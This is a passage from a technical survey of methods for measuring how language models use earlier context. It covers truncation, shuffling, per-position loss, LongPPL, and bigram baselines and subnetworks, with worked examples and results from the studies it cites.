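L_F is the full model's loss with full context, and L_trained(k) is the loss of a model trained with only k tokens of context. The first bracket measures the effect of losing information and, for k = 1, equals the bigram gap. The second is the penalty for unfamiliar input. If cutting the context of Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 model to one token gave a loss of 6.50 nats (an invented figure), that would be a rise of 3.22, of which 2.05 is the bigram gap and 1.17 is the penalty. Dividing the myopia gap of 0.12 by 3.22 instead of 2.05 would lower the pre-caching share from 6% to less than 4%.

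If the restricted model is the best of its architecture, the penalty can't be negative, so the rise in loss from truncation is an upper bound on the gap between the full model and a well-trained baseline. A small rise therefore shows that k tokens are enough to nearly match the full model's loss. A large rise could come from either the gap or the penalty. Khandelwal and colleagues make the same point when they call their own losses upper bounds.

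They also compare their results with those in *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, for which Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017) trained LSTMs on the Penn Treebank with restricted context from the start.

| Preceding words available | Perplexity | Loss above unlimited context, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 104 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 95 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 91 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 84 | 0 |

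Truncating an ordinary LSTM's context to 13 tokens raised its perplexity by 25%, or 0.22 nats. Training a model with 12 words of context, one fewer than the LSTM had, raised loss by only 0.08 nats. The 0.14-nat difference is a rough estimate of the penalty for unfamiliar input, because the two studies also used different models and training methods.

The trained curve also shows that sparse counts make n-gram models level off too early. When Chelba and colleagues treated each sentence separately, a Kneser-Ney model had a perplexity of 143 at both n = 5 and n = 9. The LSTM's perplexity fell from 106 to 93 over the same range.

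Restricted training is slow for k greater than 1. On a larger corpus, the restricted LSTMs took about ten times as long to train as ordinary ones, because the network had to reprocess the preceding words for every prediction. The transformer bigram avoids this because it can score a whole passage in one run.

### Shuffling and deleting earlier words

Truncation shows how far back the useful text is. To find out what makes that text useful, Khandelwal and colleagues gave their LSTMs 300 tokens of context and changed parts of it at test time. Shuffling words within a 20-token stretch had little effect on the loss unless the stretch was among the most recent 20 tokens. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect, but replacing it with unrelated text raised the loss. The models evidently used distant text as a rough guide to the topic and ignored its word order.

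Deleting all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than five tokens back raised perplexity on the news text by about 65%, compared with 17% when the same number of words were deleted at random. These increases again reflect both the lost information and the unfamiliar input, since ordinary English training data contains almost no text without nouns.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, removed this problem by training a separate model on each kind of altered text. They used the GPT-2 architecture and 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each model received 512 altered tokens followed by up to 512 ordinary ones. Their measure is based on usable information:

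share removed = (L_altered − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

L_full is the loss with the extra 512 tokens intact, and L_none is the loss without them. A share of 0 means the alteration did not increase the loss, and a share of 1 means the altered text was useless. The table gives results for the first 256 tokens after the altered text (near) and for the next 256 (far).

| Alteration | Removed, near | Removed, far |
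|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words, keeping each group intact | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute the preceding 512 tokens of the document | 55% | 69% |

The last row shows that topic alone doesn't explain the benefit, because earlier text from the same document usually has a similar topic. The specific words matter more. Keeping only nouns and verbs removed just 13% of the benefit for the near tokens.

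For the far tokens, keeping only content words gave a lower loss than keeping the whole text. Deleting words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that deleting them reduced overfitting. They found some support for this when filling the empty space with nouns and verbs from still further back slightly worsened the far predictions.

The finding that word order matters at a distance seems to contradict the LSTM results. Part of the explanation may be that the effect is small. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, or 0.04 nats, so removing 84% of a benefit that size raises the loss by roughly 0.03 nats per token. The transformers also had far more training data than the LSTMs and could attend directly to distant words.

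O'Connor and Andreas then repeated several alterations at test time only. They used a model that had learned to handle missing context because random amounts of its early text were replaced with padding during training. Deleting classes of words still raised its loss considerably, although the same deletions had raised loss only a little for models trained on them. In the near condition, mild shuffling was fairly harmless with both methods. Test-time results can therefore wrongly rank what matters in the context, as well as exaggerate its importance.

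### Longer contexts

Transformers that accept thousands of tokens let researchers extend the curve. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested the Routing Transformer, which has 490 million parameters and a window of 8,192 tokens, on old books from PG-19. Perplexity, measured on 220,000 tokens near the ends of the windows, stopped falling after about 2,000 tokens of context.

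A simpler version of the model, in which each layer could attend only to the previous 256 tokens, levelled off at about 1,000. It could in principle receive information from about 5,000 tokens back, because each of its 22 layers passes information further along. Limiting attention to k tokens per layer therefore differs from truncating the text to k tokens, except when k = 1.

Although the average was flat, longer context improved predictions of some tokens. About a tenth of the tokens tested had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and the Routing Transformer's predictions of these kept improving as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. Its predictions of the later pieces of split words, such as "cade" and "ro" in "Trocadero", improved up to about 5,000 tokens of context. In one novel, the heading "Chapter IV" came 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". Changing the earlier heading to "Chapter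 V" raised the loss on the later "V" by more than 10.

Most of this use of distant text was shallow. Shuffling or replacing text more than 2,000 tokens back hardly changed overall perplexity. Sun and colleagues also pasted a copy of the upcoming passage into the context. The copy helped the model greatly when it was within the last 512 tokens but did not help when it was more than 2,000 tokens back. More distant context also didn't help the model choose the true continuation of a passage from six candidates.

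Some later models benefit from context beyond the 2,000-token plateau. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), the perplexity of three long-context models fell with each increase in context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost all settings, doubling the context improved the predictions of more than 40% of tokens. That share alone is weak evidence of widespread benefit, since random changes would improve nearly half of predictions and worsen the rest. More predictions improved than got worse, which is stronger evidence.

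### Loss by position

Per-position loss requires no change to the text, because the first tokens of a passage already have little context and the last ones have much more. Wu and colleagues used it to compare their full and myopic models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reduce it to a single number, the in-context learning score:

score = (average loss at the 500th token) − (average loss at the 50th token)

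A model with an average loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th has a score of −0.4. A more negative score means a greater gain from context. Olsson and colleagues used windows of 512 tokens. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but report that other positions lead to the same conclusions. By the 50th token, a model can usually identify the language and type of document, so the score mostly excludes the benefit of that information.

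The score doesn't require giving the model unfamiliar input, but it compares losses on different tokens. If document openings are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to context length, the score will be too negative. It also doesn't measure how good a model is, since losses of 4.0 and 3.6 would give −0.4 too.

A bigram baseline could correct for differences in difficulty. Its loss should be about the same at both positions if the tokens there are equally predictable from the previous one. Subtracting the baseline's score from the full model's gives

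[L_F(500) − L_F(50)] − [L_B(500) − L_B(50)] = −[gap(500) − gap(50)]

where gap(t) is the bigram gap at position t. If the full model's score is −0.4 and the baseline's is −0.1, the bigram gap grows by 0.3 nats between the two positions. The correction is only partial, because tokens that are equally hard to predict from the previous token may still differ in how much the wider context helps.

### Perplexity on key tokens

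Average loss is a poor guide to whether a model can find and use something in a long document. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* argues that perplexity may reflect only how well a model predicts local text. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, attribute the problem to averaging over all tokens. When a model has to retrieve a number from a long list, most of its answer is a set phrase that even a short context makes predictable, so only the loss on the number itself shows whether the model found the right line.

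Their measure, LongPPL, is perplexity on key tokens alone. A separate evaluator model with strong long-context abilities selects them by two conditions:

ln p(x | long context) − ln p(x | short context) > 2

ln p(x | long context) > −2

The long context must make the token at least 7.4 times as likely as the short context does, and must give it a probability above 0.135. The difference in the first condition has the same form as the log-ratio between a full model and a bigram baseline. If the baseline replaced the short context in the earlier beekeeper example, "Marta" would meet both conditions, but "jar" would fail the second because the full model gave it a probability of only 0.02.

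The short context in the main experiments was about 4,096 tokens, long enough that unfamiliarity should hardly matter. To save time, Fang and colleagues moved the short window forward in steps of 1,024 tokens and scored all the tokens in each step together, so the actual context length varied from 4,096 to 5,119 tokens.

They tested nine models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 as evaluator. Fewer than 10% of tokens passed the first condition. This is compatible with the finding that over 40% of tokens benefit from doubling the context, because most of those gains may be far below 2 nats. The next table shows how each measure correlates with scores on three long-context benchmarks. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

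| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine models. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.84 runs from about −0.97 to −0.40. But the difference from ordinary perplexity is large, and it remained with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 as the evaluator. Perplexity on repeated word sequences, a simpler way to choose tokens that depend on earlier text, had much weaker correlations, from −0.41 to −0.05.

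The evaluator has to be a separate model. When each model selected its own key tokens, eight of the nine scores fell between 1.64 and 1.75, although the models differed widely in ability, probably because the second condition then excludes the tokens that a weak model predicts badly. Even with a separate evaluator, LongPPL measures how well a model predicts the key tokens, not how much it gains from distant text, so a model could do well partly because it uses nearby words better.

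The same contrast can guide training. Fang and colleagues weighted each token by its probability with long context divided by its probability with short context, capping the weight at 5. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model this way on PG-19 raised its LongEval accuracy to 46%, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of steps, but took 79% longer. The gain on LongBench was smaller, from 26.9 to 28.2. In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) likewise suspect that weighting all tokens equally contributes to models' difficulties with long text.

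*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses LongPPL on government reports but skips documents with fewer than 10 key tokens, because their scores sometimes became extremely large. A single bad prediction can cause this. If a document has five key tokens and a model gives one of them a probability of 0.000001, that token alone multiplies the document's LongPPL by about 16. With 50 key tokens, the factor would be about 1.3.

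The measure is also of little use on short text. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried it on written step-by-step reasoning, with short contexts of 64 and 256 tokens. The two versions had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The reasoning texts were short, so there was little distant context to correct for.

### Comparison of the methods

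The methods differ in what they keep constant, so their results are not interchangeable even when all of them are in nats.

| Method | What it holds fixed | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained bigram | Architecture, training data, tokenizer and scored tokens | One extra training run | How much does the text before the previous token lower the loss? |
| Truncation | The trained model and the scored tokens | No training, but up to one run per scored token for each k | How many recent tokens does this model need to keep its usual loss? |
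| Shuffling | The trained model, the scored tokens and the words in the context | No training at test time, or one training run per alteration to remove unfamiliarity | Does the order of the earlier words matter? |
| Per-position loss | The trained model and the unaltered text, but not the scored tokens | One ordinary evaluation | How much does prediction improve as a passage goes on? |
| Key-token perplexity | The key tokens and their full context, for all models compared | An ordinary evaluation, plus long- and short-context runs of the evaluator, which can serve for many models | How well does a model predict tokens that depend on distant text? |

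## Bigram predictions during training and inside trained models

A bigram model can also serve as a reference distribution. Researchers measure how closely a language model's probabilities for all possible next tokens match the bigram probabilities, instead of comparing losses. The bigram probabilities come from counts in the training corpus, so no baseline has to be trained. Researchers have used this method to find when in training a model predicts like a bigram model, and which of its parameters can reproduce bigram predictions by themselves.

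### Three measures of similarity

Let p_B(v | x_t) be the count-based bigram probability of a token v, and q_F(v | x_1, …, x_t) the full model's probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them at one position is

KL(p_B ‖ q_F) = Σ_v p_B(v | x_t) ln [p_B(v | x_t) / q_F(v | x_1, …, x_t)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Averaging it over many positions gives a single figure for the model.

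Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use a close relative, the bigram score:

B = −Σ_v p_B(v | x_t) ln q_F(v | x_1, …, x_t)

The score, averaged over 5,000 positions, is the cross-entropy the model would have if the next token were drawn at random from the bigram distribution instead of taken from the real text. It equals the entropy of the bigram distribution plus the KL divergence, so its minimum is the bigram entropy. A model reaches that minimum only if its predictions match the bigram distribution exactly.

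A model's distance above the floor differs from its bigram gap. In the source that repeats the symbol two steps back with probability 0.9, the bigram model gives each symbol probability 0.5, while a perfect model gives one symbol 0.9 and the other 0.1. The perfect model's bigram score is −0.5 ln 0.9 − 0.5 ln 0.1, or 1.204 nats. This is 0.511 nats above the floor of 0.693, while the bigram gap is 0.368 nats.

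The two figures differ because the score weights each token by its bigram probability, whereas tokens occur in real text with their true probabilities. Swapping the two distributions in the KL formula gives 0.9 ln (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.5) = 0.368, which is the gap. For a model that predicts perfectly, the average of this reversed divergence always equals the gap. If the symbol repeats with probability 0.999, the gap rises only to 0.685 while the distance above the floor rises to 2.76, because the perfect model gives almost no probability to a symbol that has a bigram probability of 0.5.

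The third measure uses only the tokens that occurred. A token's surprisal is −ln p, its contribution to the cross-entropy. Researchers compute every token's surprisal under both models and take the Pearson correlation r between the two lists. This requires only one number per token from each model instead of a whole distribution, but r does not reflect differences in the scale or average of the surprisals.

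*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) gives two examples of how r can mislead. Two untrained networks both make almost uniform predictions, but their surprisals have a correlation near zero because the small differences between tokens are random noise. Two unigram models that differ only in temperature, which makes all predictions sharper or flatter, have a correlation near one even though their probabilities may be far apart.

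Token frequency also raises the correlation. The logarithm of a bigram probability is a sum of two terms:

ln p(x_(t+1) | x_t) = ln p(x_(t+1)) + ln [p(x_(t+1) | x_t) / p(x_(t+1))]

The first term is the next token's frequency, and the second, the pointwise mutual information, is what the previous token adds. A model that had learned only frequencies would match the first term, and its surprisals would usually correlate with the bigram's. Probes can also benefit from frequency. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found that probes recovered the frequency term from hidden states best, and the mutual information much less well than the whole bigram log-probability.

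### From token frequencies to longer n-grams

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four networks for a million steps each and used KL divergence to compare their predictions with unigram and bigram distributions during training. An LSTM and a GPT-2-style transformer predicted from earlier text only. A bidirectional LSTM and BERT also used the text after the missing token, so their bigram distribution combined the neighbours on both sides. All four networks' predictions first approached the unigram distribution, then the bigram distribution, and then moved away from both.

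Learning token frequencies can lower the bigram divergence early in training, so the early fall alone is not evidence of bigram learning. For the two forward-only networks, the unigram distribution is on average 3.86 bits (2.68 nats) from the bigram distribution, and a network that learns token frequencies gets about that close without using the previous token. The next stage provides better evidence, because the networks were already moving away from the unigram distribution but still getting closer to the bigram distribution.

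Chang and Bergen describe this as overfitting to bigrams. They mean that the networks' predictions were temporarily closer to bigram statistics than they would be later, not that the networks were memorising their training data.

The unigram phase can make some predictions worse. The LSTM's surprisal for "lollipop" rose above the level of random guessing as its predictions approached the word's very low frequency. Models still encode token frequencies after this phase. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that a single direction encodes them in the released Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, and that in Pythia this direction develops within the first few thousand training steps.

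Hoogland and colleagues tracked the bigram score in a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters and no feedforward steps. The score was lowest at around step 900, at 0.3 nats above its floor. Until about then, zeroing the model's position vectors barely changed its loss. Without those vectors, a transformer of this kind has little information about the order of earlier tokens, so this result is separate evidence that the model wasn't yet using word order.

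Between steps 900 and 6,500, the model got much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens. By step 17,000, it had developed the two-step attention circuit that can predict "Dick" after "Moby" when "Moby Dick" has appeared earlier in the text.

A different test uses text generated by n-gram models. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, sampled sequences of 2,049 tokens from a bigram model of the Pile and measured the loss of Pythia models on them throughout training. The lowest expected loss any model can achieve on such text is the bigram entropy, 2.04 bits per byte. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again.

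Late in training, the loss of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia fell over the course of a generated sequence, which it had not done early in training. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to infer a sequence's statistics from the sequence itself. A large model can thus predict bigram text well by using a long context, so the second fall during training doesn't mean that the models went back to predicting real text like a bigram model.

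The order of the phases hardly depends on the model's architecture. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint separately, including Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They also trained Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models of 130 to 169 million parameters on the same text in the same order, with six random seeds per architecture. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of earlier text instead of attending to earlier positions.

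In all of these models, the correlation between the model's log-probabilities and those of n-grams peaked first for single words, then for bigrams, and so on for longer n-grams. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities of any two newly trained models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when their architectures differed. This sequence of peaks is therefore unlikely to be caused by attention. Later in training, the predictions of larger models moved further from those of short n-grams than the predictions of smaller models did.

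Michaelov and colleagues also predicted each model's log-probabilities from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. At its best, this regression accounted for 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. It fit best when word frequency had the most influence, so these percentages reflect a phase in which the models made little use of context. The fit then worsened, most of all in the largest models, but the regression still accounted for at least half of the variance at the end of training.

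Their test words may make the models look more like n-gram models than they are on ordinary text, because they used only sentences with no capital letters after the first word. This excludes most names, which are often hard to predict from the previous token but easy to predict from the wider passage. They also counted whole words instead of tokens, and trained the Mamba and RWKV models on only about 2 billion tokens.

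Models can also differ even when correlations are high. Fehlauer and colleagues measured KL divergence between Pythia models trained with different random seeds. The models became more alike between steps 16 and 256, as their predictions approached token frequencies, and then much less alike until step 2,000, as they began to use context. Their cross-entropy fell throughout. Models evidently go through much the same unigram phase but differ in how they first learn to use context.

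### Finding a bigram model inside a larger one

A full model's predictions move away from the bigram distribution during training, but the parameters that can produce bigram predictions remain. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for them in trained Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to about 1 billion parameters. They define a bigram subnetwork as a subset of a model's parameters that reproduces bigram predictions when all the others are set to zero.

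Testing every subset is impossible, so they trained a mask:

1. Freeze the model and give each parameter a number m, which a sigmoid function turns into a mask value between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply each parameter by its mask value and run the masked model on passages of 128 tokens.
3. Adjust the numbers m, but not the parameters, to lower a loss that rewards bigram predictions and penalises large masks.
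4. Make the sigmoid steeper at every step, so that the mask values move towards 0 or 1.
5. Stop when almost no values remain in between, and round them.

The loss is

CrossEntropy(p_B, masked model) + λ × ‖M‖₁ / |M|

The first term is the bigram score of the masked model. In the second, ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the mask values and |M| is their number, so the ratio is roughly the share of parameters kept. A larger λ produces a smaller subnetwork. With λ = 0, most masks kept about half the parameters because nothing penalised keeping useless ones. The mask doesn't cover the embeddings, the output matrix or the normalisation parameters, which stay unchanged.

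Chang and Bergen judged the results by surprisal correlation, which they found easier to compare across models than cross-entropy. The table gives the correlation with bigram surprisals for each full model and for its best subnetwork.

| Model | Full model | Best subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 0.961 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 |
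| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.582 | 0.985 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 |

The subnetworks' correlations levelled off at about 10 million parameters, regardless of model size. Much smaller subnetworks did nearly as well, such as one in Pythia 1B that reached r = 0.959 with 1.38 million parameters, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings.

The subnetwork is less self-sufficient than that percentage suggests, because it works together with about 200 million embedding and output parameters that the mask leaves in place. These hold much of the bigram information. When Chang and Bergen kept the trained embeddings of Pythia 1B but gave its layers random parameters, a mask with λ = 0 still reached a correlation of 0.986. With random embeddings as well, it reached 0.896. But the embeddings are not enough on their own, since the correlation was only 0.628 with every maskable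 parameter at zero. The larger model therefore doesn't simply contain the zero-layer transformer, and its layers have to connect the embedding parameters to the output parameters.

Most of that connection takes place early in the network. The first feedforward layer holds more of the subnetwork than any other layer at every stage of training, which makes sense because a bigram prediction needs no information from other positions. By the end of training, 82% of the Pythia 1B subnetwork was in feedforward layers and 18% in attention. About a third of the attention part was in the query and key matrices, which a strict bigram model would hardly need. Unlike the transformer bigram, the masked model still receives earlier tokens, and only its training discourages it from using them.

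The first layer also changes the hidden states sharply in the full model. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's hidden states to the input embeddings and to the final hidden states, and measured how much rotation the maps required. In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduced the median rotation needed to reach the final hidden states from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The bigram subnetworks reproduced this shift towards the next token far better than random subnetworks of the same size.

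The subnetworks were easiest to find some time after the full model began to move away from bigram predictions. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of 500,000 parameters reached a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model partly reuses these parameters for more complex predictions, which would make the bigram information harder to extract.

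To test whether the full model depends on the subnetwork, they set the subnetwork's parameters to zero. The loss rose sharply, and the models produced text that repeated a single common token, such as a line break. Removing the same number of random parameters, spread across the parts of the network in the same proportions, had almost no effect.

They also trained masks to preserve the full model's own predictions with as few parameters as possible. Removing one of these "optimal" subnetworks did about as much damage as removing the bigram subnetwork, and sometimes less, even though the optimal subnetworks were slightly larger. In Pythia 1B, the two kinds of subnetwork shared 15 times as many parameters as expected by chance. The smallest optimal subnetworks had surprisals closer to the bigram's than to the full model's, which suggests that bigram predictions are an efficient use of few parameters.

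The removal test shows that these parameters matter, but the rise in loss doesn't measure the value of bigram information. The same parameters may also help the model use context, and removing them, like truncation, gives the model unfamiliar input, which can itself raise the loss. Chang and Bergen also don't claim that a full model makes a bigram prediction in its first layer and then corrects it. A linear map can often extract bigram predictions from the input embeddings before any layer has run, so finding them at some layer is weak evidence that the model makes them there.

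### Similarity and contribution

The full Pythia 1B model's surprisals correlate with the bigram's at r = 0.632, so a linear fit to the bigram's surprisals accounts for about 40% (r²) of the variation in the model's surprisal between tokens. Neither 63% nor 40% is the share of the model's performance that the previous token accounts for. The gain from context is a difference between two average losses, and a correlation isn't affected by the averages.

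A model can make similar predictions to the bigram on easy tokens and outperform it only on the others. Suppose a news report has already described a flood in Leeds and continues "because of the flood in Leeds". The table gives invented probabilities for the five words after "because".

| Previous token | Next token | Bigram | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| because | of | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
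| of | the | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| the | flood | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| flood | in | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| in | Leeds | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| **Cross-entropy** | | 4.11 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| **Bigram gap** | | 0 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| **Correlation with bigram surprisals** | | 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

Both models match the bigram exactly on "of", "the" and "in", and both gain 1.52 nats per token from the earlier text. Model A makes "flood" 40 times as likely as the bigram does and "Leeds" 50 times as likely, but these are still its two hardest words to predict, so its surprisals have a correlation of 0.98 with the bigram's. Model B gets its whole gain from "Leeds", which becomes as easy to predict as "of", and its correlation with the bigram is only 0.48.

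A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of 10.82 nats. The bigram improves on this by 6.72 nats and each full model improves on it by 8.24, so one token of context provides 82% of the improvement for both models. Squaring the correlations would instead give 96% for model A and 23% for model B.

Real models show a similar mismatch. In the GPT-2 comparison by Wu and colleagues, the transformer bigram achieved 73% of the full model's improvement over a uniform guess, while the squared correlation for OpenAI's GPT-2 small is 39%. These figures come from different models and texts, but they need not agree even for the same model and text.

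The fall in correlation from 0.737 to 0.632 as Pythia models grow also doesn't measure how much more the larger models gain from context. When a larger model widens the gap, the correlation might fall, as it did here, or stay high if the model improves the way model A does. Agreement between top predictions has the same weakness.

The two models do differ in their per-token log-ratios. Model A's are 3.69 nats on "flood", 3.91 nats on "Leeds" and zero elsewhere. Model B's are 7.60 nats on "Leeds" and zero elsewhere.
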